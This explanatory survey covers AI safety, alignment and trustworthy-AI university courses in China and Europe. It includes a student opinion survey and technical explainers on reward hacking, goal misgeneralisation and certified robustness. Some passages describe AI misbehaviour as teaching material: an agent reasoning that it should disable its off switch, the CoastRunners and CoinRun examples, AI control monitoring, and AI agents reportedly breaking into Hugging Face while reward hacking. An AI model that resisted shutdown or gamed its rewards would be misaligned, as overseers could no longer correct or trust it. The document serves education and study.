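*Safety of Large Language Models* (2025), a short course at the Beijing Institute of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (BIMSA), covered reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The outline lists five lectures by Alexey Zaytsev between 16 and 25 April 2025, totaling about 12 hours. He taught in English, for graduate students and professionals who already knew machine learning. The outline doesn't mention credit or an exam.

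Zaytsev's first two lectures explain how large language models work and where safety problems arise in training. The third is about hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Students learn to detect them by checking answers against a database or asking the same question several times and comparing the results. The fourth covers attacks, and the fifth covers alignment, including RLHF, scalable oversight and the trade-offs between being helpful, harmless and honest. The fifth also covers constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by written rules instead of relying on human labels for harm.

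That last lecture may not have been entirely about alignment. BIMSA also has a shorter lecture list, in which the fifth lecture is about alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Tsinghua University's *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025), the course advertisement from its mathematics college, Qiuzhen College, has only this shorter list. The introduction on both pages lists recent advances in alignment as a topic, so Zaytsev probably covered the subject, though perhaps in less than a full session.

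NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese and American university, offers the fullest plan for an alignment course. The slides for the first lecture, *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, 2025), are dated 1 September 2025 and set out 15 weeks of teaching. Students spend two weeks on human values in language models and seven on methods, including data collection, RLHF and evaluation. The remaining weeks cover interpretability, how people use AI, and risks, trust and safety.

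Shen's view of alignment differs from that of Yang's group. She works on human–computer interaction as well as AI, and according to NYU Shanghai's *Clarifying and Measuring Human–AI Alignment* (2025), her research focuses on alignment in both directions, with AI systems adapting to people and people adapting to AI systems. In the lecture she complains that human feedback consists mostly of rating and ranking, and she asks the students who the human in "human-AI alignment" is. In the RLHF formula, it is whoever chose between responses A and B. A chatbot trained on the choices of a few hundred paid raters may suit those raters better than its users.

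The assignments reflect both sides of Shen's research. In one assignment, students use data about human values to change a model's behaviour, through either prompts or further training. RLHF and direct preference optimisation, a simpler related method, are optional, so a student can pass without running RLHF, although the plan includes it among the methods taught. In the other assignment, students build an interface that collects people's values and a system that adapts the AI to them. Each assignment counts for 10% of the mark and a project for 50%.

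The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) has a responsible AI course that covers many of the same problems but has no lecture on alignment. *Schedule* (2025) lists 12 lectures for autumn 2025, along with a project, two exams, and assignments on bias, explainability and privacy. Two lectures are about adversarial examples and backdoors, and others cover uncertainty, AI agents, and explanations of a model's decisions. Human feedback isn't a listed topic.

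Some of the lecture titles don't match their contents. "AI Governance and Intellectual Property" covers three topics, all on measuring uncertainty in models that combine text and images. A count of AI governance courses by lecture title would include this one, perhaps wrongly. The lecture on reinforcement learning and safety fits its title better and bears directly on the weakness of Safe RLHF. Its topics include risk-aware control and modelling the whole distribution of returns instead of just the expected return. A developer could use these methods to penalise rare disasters that an average would hide.

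| Topic | BIMSA | NYU Shanghai | HKUST (Guangzhou), responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | One lecture, if it took place as outlined | Part of the seven weeks on methods | Not listed |
| Attacks | One lecture | Not listed separately | Two lectures, and part of others |
| Interpretability | Mentioned as a research direction | Part of the final weeks | Lectures and an assignment |
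| Values and fairness | Helpful, harmless and honest answers | Two weeks, and much of the assignments | An assignment on bias |

HKUST (Guangzhou) also has an introductory course for students with no background in AI. In the syllabus, *Ethics, Privacy and Security in Artificial Intelligence*, Hu (2026) promises to discuss how civilisation will survive the rise of AI and how to preserve ethics under "the threats of extinction". The five learning outcomes concern ethics, privacy and security, with language, vision and robotics as examples, and none mentions extinction or loss of control. Students take weekly quizzes, give a presentation and write a report of up to eight pages, which counts for 55% of the mark. The syllabus is for autumn 2025, but one deadline in it is 26 May 2025, so Hu probably adapted it from an earlier term.

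Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU) uses "alignment" in yet another sense. Its course *AI Alignment and Data Governance* defines the term as bringing AI into line with human values, but covers fairness in the use of data, biased algorithms on digital platforms, and the rules that governments and firms set for data. Students practise auditing AI systems with existing tools. Yang's group would call most of this backward alignment. A graduate might be able to show that a system treats people unfairly without knowing how to train a better one.

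Shanghai Jiao Tong University taught a course called 人工智能安全技术 ("AI *anquan* techniques") in spring 2024. Zhang Zhuosheng's handouts for it grew into *Dive into LLMs*, a free online series of programming exercises meant to help beginners get started with large models. It is unclear from the course title alone how much the students learned about alignment.

Slides on aligning large language models by Huang Xuanjing of Fudan University appear to come from a talk in about 2025 rather than a course. They include a multiple-choice question about a Han Chinese pupil who has been bullied at a school with many ethnic minority pupils. The model has to say which minority the bullies probably belonged to, and the last option is "none of the above". The question tests for prejudice in a setting that Chinese students would recognise. The course catalogues of Fudan and Renmin University have not been searched,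 so either university may well offer alignment courses.

### What students thought in 2024

A survey from April 2024 gives some idea of the opinions students bring to such courses. Two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua, and published the full results in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*. They recruited participants through each university's "Treehole" (树洞), an online platform that only current students can use. They paid each participant a random amount between 3 and 20 yuan and used WeChat accounts to prevent people from answering twice.

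Most students were optimistic about AI and also wanted the state to control it.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| AI will eventually be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 17% | 64% |
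| AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the US | 26% | 61% |

Students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI, more of them put existential risk first than any other risk except surveillance. These rankings are compatible, because a student may think AI is unlikely to end humanity and still consider extinction the worst thing it could do.

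Americans seemed more worried than the Chinese students. In a YouGov poll, between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording. However, the Chinese students answered about a year after the open letter that had put a pause in the news, and they were young and highly educated, so the difference between the countries is hard to separate from differences in timing, age and education.

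The survey has other weaknesses. Students who use Treehole and answer surveys for a few yuan may not be typical even of their own universities. Men made up 60% of the respondents, which the researchers estimated was close to the true proportion, but neither university publishes its gender ratio. The 85% in favour of regulation would mean more if the survey had also asked about regulating another technology, because the same students might want the government to regulate almost anything.

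Still, a lecturer at either university in 2024 could not have assumed that students took loss of control seriously. Shen's first lecture at NYU Shanghai would have suited these students, because it uses car crashes, misinformation and stereotyped images to explain why alignment matters. The survey can't show whether an alignment course changes anyone's mind, because the researchers compared universities and genders, not students with and without such a course. It is also dated, since the students answered before the first official talks on AI between China and the US, and more than two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

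## General-purpose AI safety courses in continental Europe

A few courses in continental Europe start from the danger of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down a system that acts against their interests. Most of the Beijing students in the 2024 survey dismissed this danger. The courses cover what highly capable general-purpose models might do and whether people could still stop them.

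Like Ji's security unit in Zhejiang, a general-purpose AI safety course may begin with a threat model. The course's threat model describes how the AI model itself could end up causing harm, while the one in Ji's unit describes a person who attacks the AI model.

The usual argument is that even an agent with no malice can have a reason to disable its off switch. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will stop it first. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If it can disable the switch by losing 1 point, it can expect 10 − 1 = 9. An agent that only maximises points would disable the switch, and the same reasoning applies to almost any other task. An additional penalty of more than 1 point for tampering would change the result, provided that the operators always notice it. The argument also depends on the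 agent caring only about points, which may not be true of models trained on human writing and feedback.

### The ENS course and the Turing Seminar

The best-documented example is a French course taught by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who lists himself as head teacher since 2022. He teaches it at ENS Ulm in central Paris and at ENS Paris-Saclay. Both are *écoles normales supérieures*, selective public institutions that train many of France's researchers. At Paris-Saclay, the course is part of the MVA, a master's programme in mathematics, computer vision and machine learning, and its full title is "Turing Seminar – An introduction to AGI Safety". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

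Segerie and his colleagues started the course at EffiSciences, a French non-profit. In March 2024 they set up a separate organisation, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety. In the name, *sécurité* means safety, and CeSIA explains in a footnote that *sûreté* usually means security. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security.

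The first version at ENS Ulm had ten two-hour sessions for master's students. Salle and Segerie write in *AI Safety 101* that they drew on AGI Safety Fundamentals, an English-language curriculum. By mid-2023 the team had taught 40 students in three courses, one in the MVA and one at each school. *Introducing EffiSciences’ AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, explains that students first learned what the best models could do, then how AI might become dangerous, and finally how to interpret image models and transformers. Salle and Segerie's plan for a textbook based on the course adds faulty rewards, goal misgeneralisation, scalable oversight and governance. The teachers had about 1,000 slides, or 50 for every hour of class, but they also recommend discussions and regular exercises.

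The chapter on image models is fairly technical and introduces nine research papers. One explains feature visualisation, in which researchers choose an artificial neuron and adjust a picture until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. The result may look like a mass of fur or wheels, which suggests what the neuron detects. Another presents Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a photograph that most affected the model's answer. The chapter also mentions a paper showing that some highlighting methods produce much the same picture after researchers replace the model's parameters with random numbers, so a plausible picture may explain nothing about the model.

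The course later went from 20 hours of class to 14. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* describes seven two-hour sessions and a project, but doesn't give the marking criteria or the project's weight in the grade. Early on, the team worked with other lecturers on a final exam about AI safety for the lecturers' own course. Segerie has also assessed students' technical safety projects in another MVA course, Responsible Machine Learning.

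The teachers call their course accredited, but they don't explain how it became accredited or how many credits it carries. It may not have been hard to set up, since Dana and colleagues suggest that anyone with a suitable teacher could send "a couple of emails" to ask about running a course. An elective within an existing master's programme probably needs only the approval of the people who run the programme, while a new major at a Chinese university needs the ministry's approval.

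It is unclear whether the seminar ran in 2025–26 or will run in 2026–27. Segerie's CV, which mentions events from March 2026, still lists the teaching post as current. CeSIA's list of past courses includes the ENS course twice, without dates. The list seems to run from newest to oldest, and the seven-session version appears above an entry for summer 2024, so it probably dates from 2024–25. The MVA's *Foundations of Large Language Models* course for 2026–27 includes a session on alignment on 12 November, but this is a separate course with different teachers.

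### The claims about size and priority

About 100 ENS students a year use CeSIA's teaching materials, according to CeSIA's *Impact*. That would be up from a total of 40 students in 2023. CeSIA doesn't break the number down by school or year, or say how many students finished the course.

CeSIA's founders also claim, with varying confidence, that the course was the first of its kind. Segerie's CV describes it as the first university-accredited course in the EU on the safety of general-purpose AI, and ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?* (2026), which announces a talk by Segerie, repeats the claim. CeSIA is sure only that the course was the first in France. It puts a question mark after "the first one in continental Europe since 2022" and another after a footnote about the EU. Segerie's *Short Bio* makes the more modest claim that the course is "one of the only" such courses.

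The claim is plausible but unverified. It depends heavily on its qualifiers, because a 2019 course on robust machine learning would not disprove it, nor would a reading group that gave no credit. Verifying it would require searching European course catalogues from before autumn 2022, in many languages and under many course titles.

Dana and colleagues are less positive about the seminar's effect, writing that it "hasn't been a very efficient way of engaging people", partly because students couldn't find internships in AI safety in France. Of the 40 students, 5 wanted to develop their skills in the field further and 2 planned to teach the course the next year. The team's ten-day bootcamps did better by its own count, with 16 of 36 participants becoming "highly involved", but people who give up ten days are probably more committed from the start. These figures also track recruitment to AI safety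 work, which was the team's aim, so they are a poor measure of what the students learned.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming happens when a system meets the goal its designers stated but not the one they intended. Reward hacking is one form of it.

The standard example is an agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

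A hypothetical example shows why this is difficult to fix. Suppose a normal race takes two minutes and earns 1,000 points, while the loop takes six seconds and hits three targets worth 20 points each. In two minutes the agent can do 20 loops and earn 1,200 points. If the designers add a 300-point bonus for finishing, a normal race earns 1,300. But if the agent then learns to do the loop in five seconds, it can do 24 loops and earn 1,440. The designers have to anticipate every strategy the agent might discover.

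### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the stated goal is right. The system learns a different goal that leads to the same behaviour in training, then pursues it in new conditions where the two goals conflict.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

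Only the coin earned a reward, but pursuing "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training didn't favour the intended goal.

More varied training can separate the two. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points, 2% of the training levels have it somewhere else, and an agent that always runs right misses it in half of those. That agent earns 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 points on average, while one that looks for the coin earns 10. The difference is small, but training can use it to favor the agent that looks for the coin. In the real experiment, the failure became much less common when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

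EffiSciences held a competition on this problem for about 150 students in October 2022. According to Dana and colleagues, a later two-month competition on the same topic, held remotely with the Collège de France, counted as part of an assignment in an AI course. The team concluded that the roughly €12,000 it spent on the two events was too much for the results, and that students would have gained more from discussing the risks than from programming.

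### Telling the two apart

A simple test is to score the bad behaviour with the original reward. The circling boat scores very well under its game's rules, so the designers need better rules. The agent that runs past the coin scores nothing, which means the rules were fine and the designers need different training levels.

| | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Boat that circles for points | Agent that runs past the coin |
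| Reward in training | High | High |
| Designers' aim in training | Missed | Met |
| Reward for the bad behaviour | High | Low |
| Main remedy | Change the reward | Vary the training conditions |

The test needs some care with chatbots because their reward comes from people's judgements rather than a written rule. Suppose the raters saw only harmless requests and always preferred answers that followed the user's instructions. The chatbot later helps a user write a scam. To classify the failure, the developers could show that answer to the raters. If the raters approve, the reward is at fault. If they reject it, the chatbot has probably learned "do what the user asks" when the raters wanted "help the user without hurting anyone".

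A third possibility is a lack of skill. If the CoinRun agent had fallen into the first unfamiliar pit, its failure would not have been evidence about its goal. Its actual failure counts as goal misgeneralisation because the agent remained competent. That competence is also why goal misgeneralisation matters for loss of control. A competent system with the wrong goal can do much more before anyone intervenes than an incompetent one, which tends to fail early and visibly.

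Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation may occur in the same system. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents engaged in reward hacking and also persisted at tasks that seemed impossible. If nearly all their training tasks were solvable, persistence would have helped during training and become harmful only later, which would fit goal misgeneralisation. But this is speculation, since it depends on what their training was like.

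Somebody can notice a circling boat by watching it, but an agent that has learned the wrong goal behaves perfectly in every test that resembles its training. This is one reason to teach interpretability in the same course. Salle and Segerie's reading list includes a study of the internal workings of an agent that plays CoinRun. If interpretability methods worked reliably, researchers could check, before anyone moves the coin, whether an agent responds to the coin or to the end of the level. They can't yet assume that the methods would work as well on a large language model, and two video games are not strong evidence of how such a model would fail.

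### Courses in Germany and Spain

The German course closest to the Turing Seminar is *AI Safety* at the University of Tübingen. According to the official module description, it carries 6 credits in the European system, where a full year of study is 60. Students are expected to work 180 hours, including 60 in class, compared with 14 class hours in the French seminar. They must also complete a project and a closed-book exam.

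The Tübingen module covers attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injection, as well as hallucinations, interpretability, copyright and watermarks for AI-generated text. It also covers scalable oversight, emergent misalignment and AI control, which are more closely related to loss of control. Emergent misalignment means that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. AI control is about using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. For instance, a company might use a weaker, trusted model to check every program written by a stronger, untrusted one and send suspicious programs to a human.

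The module description lists the last run as unknown and the next as "currently not planned". However, Geiping announced in *AI Safety* that the course would run from 13 April to 20 July 2026, co-taught with Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko. Geiping posted the announcement before the term began, but it includes a lecture hall and weekly times, so the course probably ran. It was aimed at master's students in machine learning, computer science or related fields.

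Other German universities had seminars in winter 2025–26, but their credits are unconfirmed. Saarland University's *LLM safety (UdS, Winter 25-26)* (2025) is about the risks of language models that make decisions and act on their own, and its topics include privacy. The University of Freiburg's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* covers both technical and non-technical questions about how to use AI safely, ethically and for the benefit of society. RWTH Aachen's *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026* has a more traditional engineering focus, and a student could do well in it without considering whether an AI might resist being switched off. Up to 20 students work in pairs on topics such as robustness, explainability and verification (proving that a system meets its requirements).

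All four courses have English titles containing "safety", although German has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security. Their teachers may have chosen English to avoid the ambiguity, or because the research is in English. The courses therefore don't show whether having a single word for both leads to a focus on attacks.

A programme in Valencia, Spain, covers the evaluation of AI systems. *The world's first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation*, an unofficial copy of its website, advertises an expert diploma worth 15 credits for 40 participants with full scholarships. The programme was to run from February to May 2026, with 150 hours of work and a final week in Valencia. These details are provisional because no university page has yet confirmed the diploma or the credits. Charles University in Prague and the University of Tartu may also have comparable courses, but their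 catalogues have not been searched.

### Do these courses crowd out present harms?

Some critics of AI safety argue that talk of future catastrophes distracts from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions, surveillance and fraud. *Nature* made this argument in a June 2023 editorial. Applied to universities, the argument is that teaching time and academic posts are limited, so teaching about loss of control, which is uncertain, leaves less time for harms known to be happening now.

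The strength of this objection depends on what the safety teaching would replace. In a required ethics course with 14 hours of teaching, two hours on loss of control would clearly displace other material. An elective may displace only another elective, perhaps one on computer vision. The MVA has offered both the Turing Seminar and Responsible Machine Learning, so its students may have been able to take both.

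In three experiments reported in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about different effects of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. But reading a headline takes a few seconds and no money, whereas a university that hires a lecturer in AI safety may have no money left for one in AI ethics.

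Dana and colleagues say that AI ethics and AI safety overlap and complement each other, and they call for joint research. They also note that ethics is better established in French universities, which makes a small safety seminar less likely to displace it. But they want to help academics adapt their research towards safety, and a researcher who does so may have less time to study discrimination. Critics could fairly call that crowding out, even if it happens in research and not in the classroom.

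Critics can also object that loss of control is too speculative to teach. CeSIA partly answers this objection by preferring to show failures that have already happened. It generally avoids theoretical ideas such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Since the attack on Hugging Face, teachers have had a real case with a victim. The case doesn't prove that future models will escape human control altogether, but it blurs the distinction between present and future harms.

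The published topics of the Turing Seminar and the Tübingen module don't include discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers, so students who want to study these probably have to take another course.

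## Trustworthy AI courses in continental Europe

European courses on discrimination, privacy and the reliability of AI often have "trustworthy" in their titles. The term is broad, so one such course may consist of proofs about image classifiers and another of debates about human rights.

### The 2019 guidelines

The European meaning of "trustworthy AI" comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. The group published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Its 52 members came from technology companies, NGOs and universities. According to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*, they included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival. The group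 therefore probably knew about the problem of losing control of AI.

Besides the three components of trustworthy AI (lawful, ethical and robust), the guidelines set out seven requirements, which courses teach in different ways.

| Requirement | What it demands | How courses mostly teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and supervise the system | Ethics, with some engineering |
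| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reliable, and has a fallback plan | Technical |
| Privacy and data governance | The system protects personal data and uses good data | Technical |
| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions | Both |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all | Both |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits everyone, including future generations | Social science |
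| Accountability | Someone is responsible, and there are audits and redress | Ethics and law |

The courses below match the list only approximately, and none follows it item by item. A requirement seems to become a technical subject once researchers find something to calculate. They define robustness against a maximum change to an input, and privacy by a limit on how much one person's record can affect a result. Nobody has a comparable number for accountability. Environmental well-being hardly appears in the published topics, although electricity use is easy to measure.

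The word "trustworthy" in a course title doesn't prove that the guidelines influenced the course. Computer scientists use the word too, and one of the most detailed European examples comes from Switzerland, which is outside the EU.

### Technical courses in Switzerland, Austria and Germany

"Reliable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" at ETH Zurich had 13 weekly sessions between 17 September and 10 December 2025. After an introduction and a lecture on adversarial examples, students spent four weeks on methods for proving that a neural network resists them. Three lectures were mainly about privacy, and others covered attacks on language models, watermarks for AI-generated text, and evaluation. The course also covered how to turn the legal rules in the EU's AI Act into technical tests. Students built a system in a group project and took an exam that the teachers said would resemble the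 weekly exercises. It is unclear whether the course is running in autumn 2026.

In 2024, ETH Zurich's course on trustworthy AI had two lectures on fairness, one about treating similar individuals alike and one about treating groups equally. Neither is on the 2025 list, while the number of lectures with language models in their titles rose from one to four. The teachers may have dropped fairness to make time for these. But a student could have passed the 2025 course without a lecture on fairness, which is one of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

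Graz University of Technology in Austria teaches fairness as well as proofs. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (SS 2026)* (2026) lists introductory lectures by specialists from March to April, followed by student presentations until 25 June. Most students worked in pairs. The presentation counted for 60 of the 100 points, and two discussions of the research counted for 40. Presentation topics included hallucinations, attacks on language models and agents that follow norms. The course page has slides for every session except one that the teachers cancelled, so the course almost certainly ran.

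One of the Graz lectures covered shielded reinforcement learning. A shield is a program that uses a model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to a forbidden state, and blocks them. With an accurate model, it could guarantee that the boat in CoastRunners never hits another boat. It wouldn't stop the boat from circling for points unless the designers had thought to forbid that.

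A course with this title can also be about security. The University of Duisburg-Essen describes its *Trustworthy AI* (2026) as an introduction to the "security, robustness, privacy, and safety" of AI systems, which it says are vulnerable to attacks, privacy breaches and misuse. This is close to Ji's unit in Zhejiang. The course is in English and its title doesn't mention security, so the focus on attacks can't come from a word like *anquan* or *Sicherheit* in its name. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), from CISPA, a German centre for information security, is broader, covering fairness and bias as well as privacy, robustness and model confidentiality.

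### Certified robustness

The four weeks of proofs in Zurich deal with certified robustness. A tester who tries a thousand attacks on a classifier and fails has shown only that those thousand don't work. A certificate is a proof that no attack of a certain size can work. For a classifier C, an input x and a limit ε, it establishes that

C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ in which each pixel differs from x by at most ε.

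In other words, there are no adversarial examples within that distance. The simplest method, which the Zurich course calls "Box", replaces each pixel with the interval of values it could take and carries the intervals through the network.

Suppose a network reads two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and has two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The network outputs "stop" if the score is above zero. For the picture (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0 and h₂ is 0.2, so the score is 0.3 and the output is "stop".

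If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.05, the first pixel lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and the second between 0.35 and 0.45. Their sum, h₁, is between 0.9 and 1.1. Their difference, h₂, is at least 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 and at most 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. Combining the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂ gives a score of at least 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. This is above zero, so none of the infinitely many pictures the attacker could produce would change the output.

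The method is less successful with larger changes.

| Largest change ε | Score range from intervals | True score range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Certified |
| 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Safe, but not certified |
| 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 0.7 | Unsafe |

In the second row, the lowest score from the intervals combines h₁ = 0.8 with h₂ = 0.4. No real picture produces both, because the first value requires x₁ to be 0.5 and the second requires it to be 0.7. The interval method still allows this combination because it doesn't account for the two neurons sharing their inputs. In the third row, an attack does exist. Darkening the second pixel to 0.2 gives a score of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

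Other methods in the Zurich course reduce this error. DeepPoly tracks how each neuron depends on earlier ones. With ε at 0.1, it would show that x₁ cancels out, leaving a score of 2x₂ − 0.5, which is never below 0.1. Mixed-integer programming can find the exact range by treating each neuron as either on or off. But every neuron that could be in either state may double the number of cases, and 50 such neurons could produce more than a quadrillion cases.

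Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a vote on the label. In a simple version, if the winning label has a probability of at least p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the vote can't change within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. This is the straight-line distance between pictures, not a limit on each pixel. The certificate applies to the vote and not to the original network, and because p is an estimate from a sample, it holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

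All this is much harder for large language models. Interval bounds tend to widen as they pass through a network. If each layer doubled their width, 30 layers would multiply it by about a billion. Language models also multiply quantities computed from different words, and the product of two uncertain numbers is usually more uncertain than either.

A prompt has no natural ε either. A pixel can change by 0.01, but a word can only be replaced with another word, and replacing "take" with "avoid" in a question about medicine should change the answer. Researchers can list harmless substitutes instead, but five options for each of ten words already make 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions of one prompt. A jailbreak may also add whole paragraphs, which no list of synonyms would cover.

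A chatbot's output is also harder to certify than an image classifier's. The classifier produces one label, while a chatbot produces hundreds of words, and many different answers may be acceptable, so proving that the wording never changes would be pointless. Proving that the answer is never harmful would be valuable, but it would require a mathematical definition of harm. The titles of the Zurich lectures on language models include attacks, defences, privacy, watermarks and evaluation, but not certification.

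### Fairness and ethics courses

The University of Amsterdam teaches "Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality and Transparency in AI", or FACT-AI, in its master's programme in AI. The university's *Successful FACT-AI course leads to student awards* (2022) describes it as compulsory and full-time for four weeks. Problems such as a hiring algorithm that chose men much more often than women inspired the course. The course's name covers four of the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, if confidentiality counts as privacy.

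Students work in groups to reproduce a published algorithm from the field and report on whether the results hold up. This is a good exercise because companies advertise their models as fair, and students learn how much such a claim depends on the data and the chosen measure. Fernando Santos, who took over as coordinator in 2022, still lists FACT-AI on his teaching page and mentions students' success in an international reproducibility challenge. It is unclear whether the course is still compulsory.

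The University of Copenhagen's *Fair and Transparent Machine Learning Methods (FTML)* is also technical and assumes students know machine learning. They learn to measure whether a model treats groups fairly and to intervene if it doesn't.

Measuring fairness requires a definition, and the common ones conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A model that accepts exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equalised odds, which requires equal error rates for both groups, but fails demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates. To hire 100 people with parity, the model has to accept 50 from each group, so it rejects ten qualified men and accepts ten unqualified women. An employer might still prefer parity if past discrimination explains why fewer women have the qualifications. Calculation can't settle that choice,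 so fairness belongs in ethics courses as well.

VU Amsterdam's 2025–26 course *Ethical AI* has two blocks. One covers philosophical questions such as moral agency and consciousness, and the other applies ethical frameworks to system design.

The University of Helsinki's *Ethics of AI* is a free, self-paced online course for people who may never build an AI system, and anyone can take it. After an introduction, its chapters cover non-maleficence (avoiding harm), accountability, transparency, human rights and fairness, and the final chapter covers practice. The university developed the course with the cities of Helsinki, Amsterdam and London and Finland's Ministry of Finance, according to the University of Helsinki's *The Ethics of AI online course urges us to consider what technology* (2020). The intended audience included public officials, businesses and the general public.

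Unlike many open online courses, this course carries credit. The University of Helsinki's *Open online courses or MOOCs* lists it at two credits, a thirtieth of a year's study. A civil servant who finishes it should be able to ask a supplier who is responsible for a wrong decision, but probably couldn't check the supplier's claim that the model is robust. The Zurich students could probably check that claim, but might not know to ask who is responsible.

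### Two French programmes

France has a longer training programme for engineers, run by CentraleSupélec, an engineering school near Paris, and IRT SystemX, a research institute. It grew out of Confiance.ai, a state-funded programme in which companies and researchers developed methods for using AI in industry. IRT SystemX's *Mastère spécialisé® Intelligence Artificielle de Confiance* (2024) lists 406 hours of teaching over 58 days and a price of €20,000 before tax. Participants study for one week a month and spend the other three at a company. They write a thesis about a problem at work and defend it orally.

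The first class started in September 2024 with 12 participants, according to IRT SystemX's *Training the future experts of trustworthy AI* (2025). IRT SystemX's *Trusted AI Advanced Master's Degree* lists the dates for the next class as "To be determined".

The programme treats trust as a matter for systems engineering, the discipline of making all the parts of a train or an aircraft work together. Participants learn to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For an automatic braking system, these might be daylight, dry roads and speeds below 50 km/h. They also learn to verify that a system meets its specification and to validate it, which means checking whether it does what its users need. An introductory module covers law and ethics, another covers robustness, explainability and bias detection, and a third covers how people interact with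 AI systems.

Université PSL in Paris, which includes ENS Ulm, approaches the subject from the social sciences. *PSL Master in Artificial Intelligence & Society* (Poibeau, 2025) describes a two-year degree in English that combines machine learning and data science with ethics, law, economics, political science and philosophy. In the second year, students choose between governance and computational social science. Université PSL's *AI training* gives the aim as a rare "dual expertise", and graduates may go into public policy as well as research or industry. Of these programmes, this one comes closest to the requirement of societal well-being. Neither description uses the word "trustworthy", so a search for the term could easily miss the degree.

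### Can a trustworthy system pursue the wrong goal?

Suppose an employment office uses an AI system to recommend training courses that will help people find lasting jobs. In the training data, nearly everyone who left the unemployment register had found a job, so the system learned to get people off the register. This is goal misgeneralisation, and nobody notices at first because the recommendations lead to jobs.

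The office checks the system against all seven requirements. A caseworker approves each recommendation. The predictions are accurate and stable, and the office can fall back on a manual process. Personal data is secure, jobseekers receive explanations, and men and women do equally well. The system uses little electricity, and the office keeps records for auditors. Then a new rule takes people off the register as soon as they start a full-time course, and the system begins to recommend long courses that don't lead to jobs.

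A defender of the guidelines could say that the system never met the first requirement. "Human agency and oversight" is about people making informed decisions, and a caseworker who doesn't know what the system is optimising for isn't informed. The requirement also includes "human-in-command" approaches, in which people oversee the system as a whole, beyond approving single decisions, and decide whether to use it at all. Someone in command should have asked how the new rule would affect the recommendations. The requirement of robustness and safety also aims to minimise unintentional harm, so on this reading a system with the wrong goal fails by definition.

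But this defence makes the requirement almost impossible to check. If oversight is adequate only when it would catch any wrong goal, the office can't know whether it has met the requirement until it knows how to find every wrong goal. The expert group's July 2020 checklist, ALTAI, is a self-assessment for developers and users. They can confirm that a caseworker has the power to reject a recommendation far more easily than what goal the system has learned.

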